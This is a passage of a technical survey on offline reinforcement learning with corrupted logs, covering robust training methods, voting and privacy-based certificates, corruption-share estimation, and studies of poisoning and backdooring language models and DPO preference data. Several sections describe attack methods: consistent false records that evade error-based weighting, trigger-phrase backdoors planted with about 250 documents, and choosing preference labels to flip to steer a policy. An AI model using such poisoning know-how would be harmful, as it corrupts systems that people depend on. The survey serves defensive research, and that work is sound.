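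The Robust Decision Transformer adds three techniques. During training, it randomly removes some of the internal features that represent each state, action and return, so that it doesn't depend on any one feature. It also gives less weight to records that it predicts badly, using the weight exp(−βδ²), where δ is the prediction error. With β = 1, an error of 2 reduces a record's weight to about 2 percent of its maximum. Finally, it replaces recorded actions and rewards with its own predictions when the prediction errors are far outside the usual range.

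The researchers again altered 30 percent of the data by up to one standard deviation. They kept only 10 percent of the episodes for the three running robots and 1 percent for a set of tasks with a robotic hand, and added a simulated kitchen. The averages cover nine tasks with corrupted states, actions or rewards:

| Method | Random corruption | Adversarial corruption |
|---|---|---|
| UWMSG | 3.5 | 4.4 |
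| RIQL | 29.3 | 30.1 |
| Behaviour cloning | 31.1 | 25.5 |
| Decision Transformer | 45.1 | 41.7 |
| Robust Decision Transformer | 57.8 | 54.3 |

UWMSG scored close to zero on the robotic hand and in the kitchen under nearly every kind of corruption, and CQL was also near zero on the hand. Such methods may need more data than these logs contain, so UWMSG's average of 3.5 does not mean that its weights are useless. Xu, Yang and colleagues improved RIQL's overall performance considerably by using a transformer for its policy, so some of the advantage comes from the architecture. Still, the comparison shows that RIQL's lead on large replay logs does not carry over to small ones.

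### Repairing data and smoothing the fit

Most of these methods assume that false records look unusual to the learner. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes TRACER, which learns a probability distribution over the value of each action rather than a single value, using the recorded states, actions and rewards as evidence. Corrupted records tend to produce distributions with high entropy, so TRACER reduces their influence. Yang, Wang and colleagues report that it outperforms earlier methods whether one element of the data is corrupted or several are corrupted at once.

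*ADG* (2025) repairs the log before policy learning starts. It trains a diffusion model, a type of generative model that learns to remove noise, to detect corrupted records and restore them. In most of its tests, ordinary algorithms trained on the repaired log did better than their robust variants. If that result holds, cleaning the data could provide much of the improvement that RIQL makes over IQL.

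*Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, from November 2025, leaves both the data and the loss function alone and changes the optimiser. Each update first moves the value network's parameters a short way in the direction that most increases the loss. It then computes the gradient there and applies it to the original parameters. This favours solutions where small changes in the parameters make little difference. The tests corrupted either the observations alone or a mixture of observations, actions and rewards, again in 30 percent of the data:

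| Corruption | IQL | IQL, new optimiser | RIQL | RIQL, new optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.5 | 44.4 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| Adversarial | 22.5 | 36.0 | 38.2 | 40.1 |

Under random corruption, RIQL did no better than plain IQL in these reruns. The tests left out corrupted next states, where RIQL had gained most in 2023. The new optimiser helped IQL in all 12 combinations of robot and corruption but made RIQL worse in 4 of them. With only three random seeds, some of these differences may be noise.

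Choosing the settings is also difficult. The researchers used different step sizes for different robots, algorithms and types of corruption. Ye and colleagues tuned the scale of UWMSG's weights, and the best value of the Robust Decision Transformer's β varies by task. A hospital with one corrupted log has no clean environment in which to compare such settings, so it may not reach the published scores.

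### Benchmarks in 2026

Two papers from 2026 test robustness more broadly, but neither uses logs that an attacker has altered. In *Drift Q-Learning*, Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues (2026) replaced 20 to 40 percent of the actions with random ones during data collection. Their method did best at every level on a robotic-arm task. In a maze it came first only at 40 percent, and an older method, ReBRAC, did better at the lower levels. If the collector actually took the random actions, the recorded outcomes are genuine, and the test measures robustness to clumsy behaviour more than to false records.

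In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared robust algorithms under 273 changes to the environment, such as different friction, noisy sensors or delayed actions. They introduced the changes after training each policy, so they studied the robust MDP problem, not corrupted data. The robust offline methods mostly performed about as well as the ordinary algorithms they build on. Success at the robust MDP problem also does not necessarily carry over to corrupted data. Xu, Yang and colleagues trained RORL, an offline method designed for noisy sensors at test time, on corrupted data, and it failed on their tasks.

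### Attackers who ignore the defence

In the main experiments on corrupted logs, the attacker did not adapt to the defence. The adversarial noise used to test RIQL, the Robust Decision Transformer and the sharpness-aware optimiser came from value functions trained in advance. This noise is harsher than random noise, but it targets a different learner from the one being tested. The UWMSG experiments compared results with and without the weights under the same kinds of corruption. These experiments therefore support claims about faulty sensors and attackers who do not know the algorithm, but they provide little evidence about attackers who do.

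The Huber loss limits the effect of extreme targets, but such an attacker could make the false targets all wrong by δ in the same direction, which pulls on the fit as strongly as making them wrong by 10δ. The attacker could also use false records that are consistent with one another, as backdoor records are designed to be, because weights based on prediction error or disagreement miss them. The Robust Decision Transformer could even add to the damage by overwriting true records of a rare action when a larger number of false records contradict them.

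A fair test would give the attacker a copy of the defended algorithm and a fixed budget. The attacker would choose which records to alter, and how, by training the defended learner on many altered versions of the log and keeping the version that did the most damage. This takes a lot of computation because every attempt requires a full training run. But an attacker who could alter 30 percent of a million-record log, or 300,000 records, might well have the computing power for this.

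## The view that each decision should carry its own certificate

Even a fair test of this kind would show only what one attacker managed to find. A certificate guarantees that no attack up to a stated size could change the decision, even if the attacker knows the algorithm. Robust regression also covers all attacks within its budget, but it bounds the expected return, which barely falls even if a policy fails every patient with a rare condition. A doctor looking at one recommendation needs to know whether a few altered trajectories could have produced it. Liu and colleagues add that the theoretical bounds measure the distance to an optimal policy that is unattainable in practice, so they rarely give an operator a usable number.

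### Fifty policies and a vote

The main method comes from image classification. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split a training set into disjoint parts, train one classifier on each and return the most common answer. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, adapt this to offline reinforcement learning:

1. A hash function, which is a fixed rule for turning data into a number, assigns each trajectory to one of u partitions. For video games, the rule adds up all the pixel values in the trajectory and takes the remainder after division by u.
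2. An ordinary offline algorithm trains one policy on each partition.
3. In each state, every policy votes for an action, and the system takes the action with the most votes. In a tie, the action that comes first in a fixed order wins.

Because the hash depends only on the trajectory itself, adding or deleting a trajectory changes one partition and leaves the policies trained on the others unchanged. This works only if training is deterministic, so Levine and Feizi sort the data in each partition and fix the random seed.

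Suppose 50 policies vote on a treatment, 34 for A and 16 for B. The proof assumes that a single added or deleted trajectory gives the attacker complete control of one policy. Each captured policy can switch its vote from A to B, which closes the gap by two. After nine switches the vote is 25 to 25. If A comes first in the fixed order, A still wins and the certificate is 9. If B comes first, the ninth switch is enough to change the decision, so the certificate is only 8. In general it is

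K = ⌊ (n_A − n_B − t) / 2 ⌋

where B is the strongest rival, n_A and n_B are the votes, and t is 1 if B wins ties and 0 otherwise. Wu and colleagues prove that no larger number is valid for every training algorithm.

K counts additions and deletions, so replacing a trajectory counts as two changes. The false version may be assigned to a different partition from the original, so one replacement can corrupt two policies. A certificate of 9 therefore covers only four replaced trajectories. Levine and Feizi avoid this double counting for attackers who can change only the labels of images by leaving the labels out of the hash. Similarly, if an attacker can change only rewards, hashing only the recorded states and actions would let a certificate of 9 cover nine altered trajectories.

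### Adding votes from earlier states

In some states the policies disagree even without an attack, for example when the ball is about to reach the paddle in the video game Breakout. A small change to the log can then flip the vote just when the action matters. Wu and colleagues try to widen the winning margin by adding up the votes from the last W states.

In the paper's example, six policies split three to three in the current state, so the certificate is 0. Over the last seven states, the votes total 36 to 6. An attacker who captures a policy that always voted for the leading action can switch seven votes, which reduces the lead of 30 by 14. Capturing two such policies leaves a lead of 2, and capturing a third reverses it, so the certificate rises to 2.

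Another version picks the window length with the largest average margin. In the example, it picks a window of eight states, but its certificate is only 1 because an attacker who controls two policies can give a one-state window the largest average margin and then win the vote in that window.

### From one action to a whole episode

These certificates apply only to the states that the agent visits. If an attack changes one action, the agent may reach states that have no certificate. In a deterministic environment, the agent takes the same actions and passes through the same states as long as the attack is no larger than the smallest certificate along the path. For larger attacks, Wu and colleagues search for the lowest return that the attacker could cause.

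The search needs to know which actions an attack of a given size could produce. Suppose the votes are 26 for A, 14 for B and 10 for C, and ties go to the earlier letter. Up to size 6 only A is possible. At size 7 the attacker can make B win by 21 to 19, and at size 9 C can win with 19 votes, since A then has at most 18. The search proceeds as follows:

1. Run the unattacked policy once and record its return.
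2. Find the smallest attack size at which a new action becomes possible in some state already explored.
3. Follow that action to the end of the episode, trying every possible action in each new state on the way.
4. Record the lowest return found so far as the bound for that size, and go back to step 2.

The number of paths can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, so the researchers stopped after 400 steps in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, and after 75 in Breakout. They could search full episodes of Highway, a driving simulator, because each has only 30 steps. With 50 policies and no attack, the returns over these lengths were 4 in Freeway, 2 in Breakout and 28.31 in Highway. Because the Breakout bound starts at only 2, it is of very little use for judging a full game.

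Adding votes over several states makes finding the exact set of possible actions NP-complete, so Wu and colleagues use a larger set that is easier to compute. The bound remains valid but may be lower than necessary.

### How large the certificates are

Wu and colleagues trained policies with three algorithms: DQN, a standard method that estimates Q-values with a neural network, and two relatives that estimate the whole distribution of returns. They used 30 or 50 partitions, and also 100 for Highway. These are the results for DQN with 50 partitions, where the largest possible certificate is 25:

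| Environment | Return: one policy, all data | Return: vote | Return: vote over 4 states | Average certificate: vote | Average certificate: vote over 4 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.00 | 10.95 | 11.65 | 16.8 | 17.2 |
| Breakout | 97.60 | 60.25 | 14.95 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Highway | 28.90 | 29.05 | 13.43 | 7.2 | 6.3 |

Even a certificate of 25 covers only about 0.02 percent of the 121,892 trajectories in the Freeway log and 0.01 percent of the 209,049 in the Breakout log. The average certificate on Breakout covers one replaced trajectory. More partitions help, since the average certificate with 30 policies was only 9.9 on Freeway and 1.1 on Breakout.

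Combining votes over several states raised the certificate slightly on Freeway, where moving forward is nearly always right. It made results worse in the other two environments, which require frequent changes of action. On Breakout, the return was three quarters lower than with the simple vote, and the certificate did not grow.

### Certificates from noisy training

Liu and colleagues take a different route, through differential privacy. This technique was developed to protect the people whose data go into a model, by limiting how much any one item can influence the result. At each training step, the algorithm draws a random batch, scales down any gradient above a fixed size, and adds random noise. To protect whole trajectories, it limits the combined update from each trajectory instead. For any two logs that differ in at most r items, and any set S of possible policies, training then satisfies

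Pr[policy from log 1 is in S] ≤ e^τ · Pr[policy from log 2 is in S] + δ

The privacy literature usually writes ε for τ, which has nothing to do with the corruption share. For a given amount of noise, the guarantee gets weaker as r grows. If returns lie between 0 and b, and J is the expected return without the attack, the expected return after it is at least

e^(−τ) · (J − bδ)

With J = 80, b = 100, τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, for example, the attacked policy still earns at least 48.5.

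To certify single actions, Liu and colleagues train 50 policies with different random noise and estimate how often training leads to each action. The certificate is the largest r for which the most frequent action is guaranteed to remain the most frequent. Because they estimate these frequencies from a sample, the certificates hold with 99.9 percent confidence, whereas *COPA*'s are certain. But their method needs no tree search, so it can bound returns in random environments and for continuous actions.

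These are the average certificates for DQN, including a rerun of *COPA* with 50 partitions:

| Game | Training | Return | Altered records | Altered trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No noise | 20.1 | none | none |
| Freeway | Noise level 2 | 16.6 | 145.5 | 58.7 |
| Freeway | Noise level 3 | 16.0 | 160.0 | 102.4 |
| Freeway | *COPA* | 16.4 | none | 10.1 |
| Breakout | No noise | 385.4 | none | none |
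| Breakout | Noise level 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | Noise level 2 | 268.4 | 17.7 | 16.9 |
| Breakout | *COPA* | 325.7 | none | 6.6 |

At a similar return, noisy training gives a certificate almost six times as large on Freeway but only slightly larger on Breakout. Certificate size also depends heavily on the method of accounting for privacy loss. The table uses Rényi differential privacy. With the more common (τ, δ) accounting shown above, the Freeway certificate at noise level 2 falls from 58.7 trajectories to 0.7.

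Liu and colleagues also report guaranteeing at least half of the Freeway return with 7.17 percent of the trajectories altered, compared with 0.008 percent for *COPA*. The two percentages seem to refer to different logs, so the roughly 900-fold ratio between them may not reflect the actual improvement. Liu and colleagues' Freeway log has 976 trajectories, and 0.008 percent of that would be less than a tenth of one trajectory. If the smaller figure refers to the original log of 121,892 trajectories, the comparison is between about 70 altered trajectories and about 10.

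The largest certified attacks are on HalfCheetah, one of the running robots. Noise lowered its return from 96.5 to 87.0. The certified minimum is 48.8 with 200 of the 2,000 trajectories altered and 23.2 with 400. When the researchers reversed the signs of all rewards in 200 and 400 trajectories, the return fell only to 68.5 and 61.0, respectively. A more carefully chosen attack might come closer to the certified minimum.

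### Certificates beyond reinforcement learning

Ghitu and Wicker (2026) later applied voting to language models in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They split 50,000 examples of software-tool use into 500 parts and trained a small model on each. The median certificate was 249 changes, or 0.5 percent of the examples, out of a maximum of 250. The vote picked the right tool 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the model before this training. Voting raised the time per answer on a single graphics processor from 0.3 seconds to 150.

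Ghitu and Wicker also compute how many changes an attacker would need to produce one particular harmful output. *COPA* answers the same question for a single vote when it lists the possible actions. Voting can also help beyond the certified range. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker altered 10 percent of a set of human preference data, far more than a vote of 20 models can certify against. In the case where the attack worked best on a single model, voting cut its success rate from 48.9 to 5.7 percent.

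Other researchers track how far altered data could move a model's parameters during training. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) gives valid certificates but may fail to certify some safe decisions. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents the first method that certifies every safe decision and no unsafe ones.

### A certificate for the wrong ad

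Splitting the log leaves each policy with little data. In the click log example, each display is a one-step trajectory with its own ID for the hash. If ad A's 1,000 records are spread evenly over 50 partitions, each policy is trained on only 20 of them, and the radius for A grows from 0.043 to 0.304. On the clean log, all 50 cautious policies vote for B, and the certificate is 24 or 25, depending on the tie rule.

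To change one policy's choice by altering rewards, an attacker must turn seven of that policy's non-clicks on A into clicks. Changing the choices of half the policies takes about 180 altered records, compared with 87 for a single cautious learner. The certificate covers far fewer than 180 changes because its proof assumes that every altered record can change one policy's choice.

Now suppose that nobody has altered the log and that A really is better, with a true mean of 0.60. The single cautious learner correctly chooses A. But in each partition A's lower bound is only about 0.30, compared with 0.51 for B, so nearly all 50 policies vote for B. The platform shows the worse ad, with a certificate close to the maximum. The vote count doesn't reveal the mistake, because it measures only how hard the decision is to change.

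The problem is worst in rare situations. If a log of 10,000 episodes contains 10 patients with some condition, at least 40 of the 50 policies were trained without any of them. Those policies may still agree on a treatment, but only by extrapolating from other patients. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) eases the trade-off in classification by using each sample to train several models.

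The meaning of a certificate also depends on how the log is divided into trajectories. A hospital could log a patient's ten admissions as one trajectory or as ten. Falsifying the patient's whole history would then alter one trajectory or ten, although the false records are the same. Longer trajectories let a certificate cover more records, but they leave fewer trajectories to divide among the partitions. With 50 partitions, each policy gets about 20 of the 976 Freeway trajectories, compared with about 2,400 from the larger log.

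### Why nobody has to assume a corruption share

Unlike R-LSVI, which needs the corruption share as an input, the voting method calculates its certificate from the log. Ghitu and Wicker point out that this log doesn't have to be clean. Suppose the vote on the log at hand gives a certificate of 9, and an attacker has made at most nine additions or deletions. Undoing them also takes at most nine changes, so the clean log would have led to the same action. This reasoning extends to backdoors planted through the log, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it holds only if the trigger would not have fooled a system trained on clean data.

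This may seem to conflict with the proof that no learner can do well on both clean and corrupted logs without knowing which it has. In the proof's two-armed example, arm 1 has 100 of the 100,000 records, all with a reward of 1. If a random hash spreads the records over 50 partitions, about seven partitions contain no record of arm 1. A policy that picks the arm with the higher average chooses arm 1 in the other 43, and the certificate is 18 if arm 1 wins ties.

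The vote is the same whether the log is clean or corrupted. In the corrupted case, the system picks an arm that never gives a reward. The certificate is still correct, but it covers at most 18 changes and the attacker has altered 100 records. The impossibility result is about how good a decision is, while the certificate is only about whether a small change to the log could alter that decision. An operator who wants to know whether this decision was tampered with still has to judge whether an attacker could have made more than 18 changes.

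Certificates for returns do concern quality, but computing them requires information that the log does not contain. Wu and colleagues search through the real, unaltered environment, and Liu and colleagues run their policies in it 500 times. A hospital cannot try thousands of treatment paths on patients, and an operator who can safely test a trained policy can measure its return directly. These bounds are therefore most useful for comparing training methods on a trusted log before any attack.

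## Whether the altered share can be known, and whether it is a share at all

A vote certificate requires no estimate of how much an attacker altered, but it does not guarantee the quality of the decision. Guarantees about quality require a value for ε or ζ, which critics doubt anyone can supply. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) notes that the contamination share is usually unavailable in practice, and Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, make the same point about tight upper bounds on it. Since a clean log and a corrupted one can be identical, the value has to come from outside the log and may be wrong.

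### What a wrong guess costs

In the two-armed log described earlier, all 100 records of arm 1 show a reward of 1. Either the log is clean and arm 1 always pays, or it is corrupted and arm 1 never pays. If the learner subtracts the simple margin for an assumed number of altered records, the results without sampling error are:

| Altered records assumed | Arm 1: lower bound | Arm 2: lower bound | Choice | Loss if the log is clean | Loss if it is corrupted |
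|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.500 | Arm 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 0.75 | 0.500 | Arm 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.499 | Arm 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.499 | Arm 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

The learner's choice changes when it assumes that 51 records were altered. An allowance of 75 is still too small for the corrupted case, because arm 1's lower bound is 0.25, above its true mean of 0. The guarantee has failed, although the learner happens to pick the right arm.

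The inequalities behind the clean-data bound show how the two kinds of error differ. If the attacker alters m records and the learner allows for m̂, its loss relative to any action ã is at most

2b(ã) + (m + m̂)/N(ã) + max(0, m − m̂)/N(â)

where b is the sampling radius and â the action it chooses. An allowance that is too large adds a cost that depends on how common the good action ã is in the log. An allowance that is too small adds one that depends on how common the chosen action is, and an attacker can arrange for that to be a very rare one. In the click example, with 100 altered records and ad B as the comparison, the bound is 0.016 for the correct allowance. It rises to 0.034 if the learner allows for 1,000 records and to 0.104 if it allows for 10.

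Overestimating the altered share does less harm than underestimating it as long as the best action is common. If the best action is rare, a learner that overestimates may never choose it. Suppose a clean log contains two actions, and the rarer one is better by 0.1. A learner that assumes ε = 0.01 and uses the simple margin picks the better action only if it makes up at least about 9 percent of the log. With R-LSVI's square-root penalty, it must make up about 22 percent, ignoring constants. Neither threshold falls as the log grows, so if a hospital had given the better treatment to one patient in twenty, the learner would reject it even with a million patients in the log.

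In algorithms for preference data, the assumed share enters in several places at once. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* uses it to decide how many comparisons to discard, to set the penalty, and to set the radius of the confidence set for the rewards, which under partial coverage is

6εH√d + (2d/m) · log(Hm/δ)

for m comparisons. With 20 steps, 10 features, a million comparisons, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first term is 3.8 and the second is 0.0004. The radius is thus almost exactly proportional to the assumed share. If the true share is 1 percent and the learner assumes 0.1 percent, its radius is a tenth of what the proof requires.

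### Estimates adapt more easily than intervals

Jain and colleagues give a general method for converting any robust estimator that needs a tight bound on the altered share ε into one that is about as accurate without it. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) points out that an older technique, Lepski's method, also achieves this in most settings. Lepski's method runs the estimator for a series of assumed shares and draws a ball around each estimate, with a radius equal to the error bound for that share. All balls for shares at or above the true one contain the true value, so they overlap. The method then picks the smallest share whose ball overlaps the balls for all larger shares. The estimate for that share is within three times the true share's error bound of the true value.

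The statistician still doesn't know the true share, though, and so can't tell how large that error bound is. The estimate is good, but nobody can put a valid interval of the right width around it. This matters for a pessimistic learner, which subtracts the interval's width from its estimate. It also explains why R-LSVI can run without knowing ε under full coverage, where it needs only estimates, but not under partial coverage, where it needs a penalty.

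Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, work out the price for Gaussian data under Huber's mixture model. With n records in d dimensions and a known ε, the best confidence set for the mean has a diameter of order √(d/n) + ε. If the statistician knows only that ε is at most 5 percent, it becomes

1/√log(n/d) + 1/√log(1/ε)

The first term remains even when the data are clean. Halving an ordinary interval takes four times as many records, but halving this one raises the required number to the fourth power, for instance from a thousand to a trillion, because a contaminated Gaussian with one mean can look the same as a clean Gaussian with a different mean. Computing the best set is also infeasible in high dimensions. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of algorithms that use the data only through averages, halving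 the diameter also raises the required number of records to about the fourth power.

Gaussian data are a favourable case because the statistician knows the shape of the distribution and can look for departures from it. Click data have no such shape to check against. If up to 5 percent of an ad's records may be false, an observed average of 0.55 is compatible with any true mean from about 0.53 to 0.58, even if the data are clean, and collecting more data does not narrow that range.

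Some experiments suggest that guessing the corruption share wrongly does little harm to estimates. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) set the true share at 20 percent and varied the assumed share from 1 to 46 percent. Most of the estimators that take the share as an input had nearly the same error across that range, and only one got worse when the assumed share was too low. These results are reassuring about the regression step in a robust learner, but they don't apply to the penalty, which the learner computes directly from the assumed share.

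### Bounding the share from outside the log

Records of where data came from can give a rough idea of what an attacker could reach. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a collection of images and captions from the web, at about $60 for some 40,000 items. Each figure covers only one route of attack, and the rest of the dataset may be open to attack too, so a developer should treat each as the minimum share to allow for.

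If every record carries a label for its source, the learner can do better than a single ε. Suppose 900 of ad A's 1,000 records come from the platform's own servers and 100 from a partner the platform doesn't trust. Keeping all 1,000 requires a margin of 0.1 for A, while dropping the partner's records widens A's radius only from 0.043 to 0.045. So a margin makes sense when some records are false and nobody knows which, but if the suspect records are known, leaving them out is usually better.

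An audit can provide a trusted subset by checking a sample of records against a source the attacker could not alter, such as paper charts. If 3,000 records drawn at random from the whole log are all correct, ε is below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. But this bound does not rule out the attack on ad A, which needs only 87 of 100,000 records. An audit of 1,000 random records would miss all 87 with a probability of 42 percent. Checking 100 records of each of the ten ads takes the same effort and would miss them all with a probability below 1 in 10,000. If the 100 records of A are all correct, the false share among A's records is below 3 percent, and a margin of 0.03 for A is enough. Such checks are not possible for every record, since a laboratory can sometimes retest a stored blood sample but nobody can establish afterwards whether a click was genuine.

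Collecting the data twice helps if the attacker can reach only one of the logs. With 1,000 records of A in each log, the two averages should differ by no more than the sum of their radii, 0.086. If an attack raises one average by 0.1, the difference would exceed this limit about three times in four. The comparison doesn't show which log was altered, and the averages will still agree if the attacker has altered both logs in the same way.

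Limiting how much each contributor can supply bounds the number of corrupted records rather than their share. If each account can add at most 10 records and the attacker controls at most five accounts, then m is at most 50, however large the log is. For ad A, the margin falls from 0.05 to 0.0005 if the log grows a hundredfold, whereas with a fixed ε it would stay at 0.05. The weak point is the assumed limit on the attacker's accounts, because fake ones can be cheap. Experiments on language models also suggest that some attackers need only a fixed number of records, however large the dataset is.

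### 250 documents

Souly and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, published their study in October 2025. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and twice as many tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and trained a model for every combination with each of three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

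The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured success by how much perplexity increased after the trigger. Perplexity is higher the less predictable a text is, and an increase of 50 meant noticeably broken text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size, but with 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest.

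They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later and much shorter stage of training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Their fitted curve implies that an 80 percent success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples with the smallest dataset and 34 with the largest. They caution that small changes to the data could change the curve's formula.

These results concern language models that learn to predict text, mostly in pretraining, not offline reinforcement learning. The models do not maximise a reward, subtract a penalty for scarce data or have a comparison policy. In its account of the study, Anthropic restricts the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. In tests with a different backdoor, which made a model switch to German, further training on 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo,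 and similar training almost eliminated it in a smaller model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the full safety training that commercial models receive.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the number and the share of poisoned examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs. Whether a backdoor took hold depended on the number, and none did with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studied untargeted damage by corrupting a share ε of the pretraining text at random. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text roughly followed Cεᵃ, where C and a depend on the model and the length of training. Under such a law, the harm from a fixed number of bad documents disappears as the dataset grows. So for language models, general damage seems to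 depend on the share of corrupted data, and the success of a backdoor on the number of poisoned examples.

### How much true evidence stands in the way

The click example suggests why. To make the cautious learner switch from B to A, the attacker must outweigh A's genuine records. If the log grows a hundredfold and A keeps its one percent share, the number of alterations needed rises from 87 to about 5,400, which is close to a fixed share. If the platform stops showing A and only the other ads' records accumulate, the number stays at about 87.

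The attacker could also invent a new ad, which has no genuine records, and add fake displays that all end in a click. Nine of these displays are enough to raise the new ad's lower bound above B's, and ten are enough however large the log is. A backdoor attack works similarly, because hardly any genuine records contradict the false ones.

For a defender, a fixed number of false records does not invalidate a share-based guarantee, since ten records are within ε = 0.001 for any log of at least 10,000. But the assumed share becomes far too large as the log grows. With ten million records, the learner would allow for 10,000 alterations and reject rare good actions unnecessarily, when an allowance of 10 would already block the invented ad. An allowance of 10 would not, however, stop an attacker who wants to promote A, which would require altering about 5,400 records. The right margin therefore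 depends on the attacker's goal, which the share-based approach was meant to avoid guessing.

### Preference data

Learning from human preferences is a useful test case because researchers have proved guarantees for the learner and designed attacks against it. The log contains pairs of trajectories, each with a label for the one that a person preferred. The usual model, named after Bradley and Terry, assumes that a person prefers trajectory τ over τ′ with probability

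1 / (1 + exp(r(τ′) − r(τ)))

where r is the total reward. The labels only carry information about differences in reward. If both trajectories in every pair share some feature equally, the learner can't find out what that feature is worth. Full coverage must therefore hold for the differences between trajectories as well as for single steps.

Mandal and colleagues let the attacker alter both labels and trajectories in a share ε of the pairs. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* bounds the combined gain from deviating for k players. In full, but without the sampling terms, the bounds are of these orders:

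| Players | What the log must cover | Effect of corruption |
|---|---|---|
| One | Every direction | (H³ + √(Hd)) · ε^(1−o(1)) / ξ |
| One | A comparison policy, measured by κ | cH²d√(κε) + H^(5/4) d^(3/4) (κε)^(1/4) |
| One | A comparison policy, measured by a generalised ratio G | cGH²d^(3/2) √ε |
| k | Every direction | (1/ξ_R + 1/ξ_P) · Hk · ε^(1−o(1)) |
| k | An equilibrium and each player's deviations from it | (1/√C_R + 1/√C_P) · H^(5/2) k d^(3/4) √ε |

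The expression ε^(1−o(1)) means slightly worse than ε. The letters ξ and C stand for minimum coverage, with R for trajectory differences and P for single steps. The known lower bounds are linear in ε and assume full coverage, so it is still unknown whether √ε can be avoided under the weaker conditions.

The constant c measures how much an error in an estimated probability distorts the estimated reward difference. It is 4 for evenly matched trajectories but about 485 million when the rewards differ by 20, because people then almost always prefer the better trajectory and their labels give little information about the size of the difference. The full theorem for several players under complete coverage has a similar factor, e^H, which the table's shorter form omits. These guarantees are therefore most useful for short tasks or for comparisons between trajectories of similar quality.

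Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study attacks on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in which the attacker can only flip existing preference labels. The victim uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The policy is log-linear, meaning the log-probability of each response is linear in its features, up to a constant. Under these assumptions, flipping a label changes the gradient of the training loss by a fixed vector, whatever the current policy is. The attacker looks for a small set of labels whose vectors add up to −g, where g is the gradient of the clean loss at the target policy, so that training on the altered labels ends at that policy. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard in general, so the paper gives two approximate methods, one based on lattices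 and one greedy.

Each vector has a length of at most 2β, where β is a setting of DPO, so the attack needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips. The paper also derives conditions under which no attack with K flips can succeed, and these show that varied data protect the learner. If every vector has length 1 and g has length 10, ten flips may be enough when all the vectors point the same way, but the attacker needs at least 100 when they are perpendicular to one another.

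In a test on 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, both methods found exactly the seven labels that the attack required. The policy trained on the altered labels was about 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the target. But Yang and colleagues had created the target by flipping seven labels, so they knew that a small attack existed. The test shows that the methods can find such an attack, but it does not establish how many flips an attacker would need to produce a harmful policy they chose themselves. The seven flips also made up 14 percent of the labels. The attacked policy was trained with ordinary DPO, without trimming, so the result does not contradict the guarantees.

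The lower bound on flips helps show how an attack must scale with the dataset. The gradient g is a sum over all comparisons, plus a regularisation term. If the dataset doubles and the new comparisons resemble the old ones, g roughly doubles for a fixed target, and so does the minimum number of flips. For attackers who add new pairs instead, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, derive bounds that depend on the size of the existing dataset and on how well it covers the features. In Yang and colleagues' summary of the result, the number of added pairs grows linearly with the dataset. The theory of attacks in this setting therefore also suggests treating the altered data as a share of the dataset.

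A trigger changes the calculation even in the log-linear model. Suppose the target policy differs from the clean one only in the weight of a feature that no existing pair contains. The clean comparisons then contribute nothing to g in that direction, and only the regularisation term penalises the change, so the number of added pairs the attacker needs no longer depends on the size of the dataset. Someone who can only flip labels cannot plant such a trigger, because no existing pair contains it.

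### An experiment on log size

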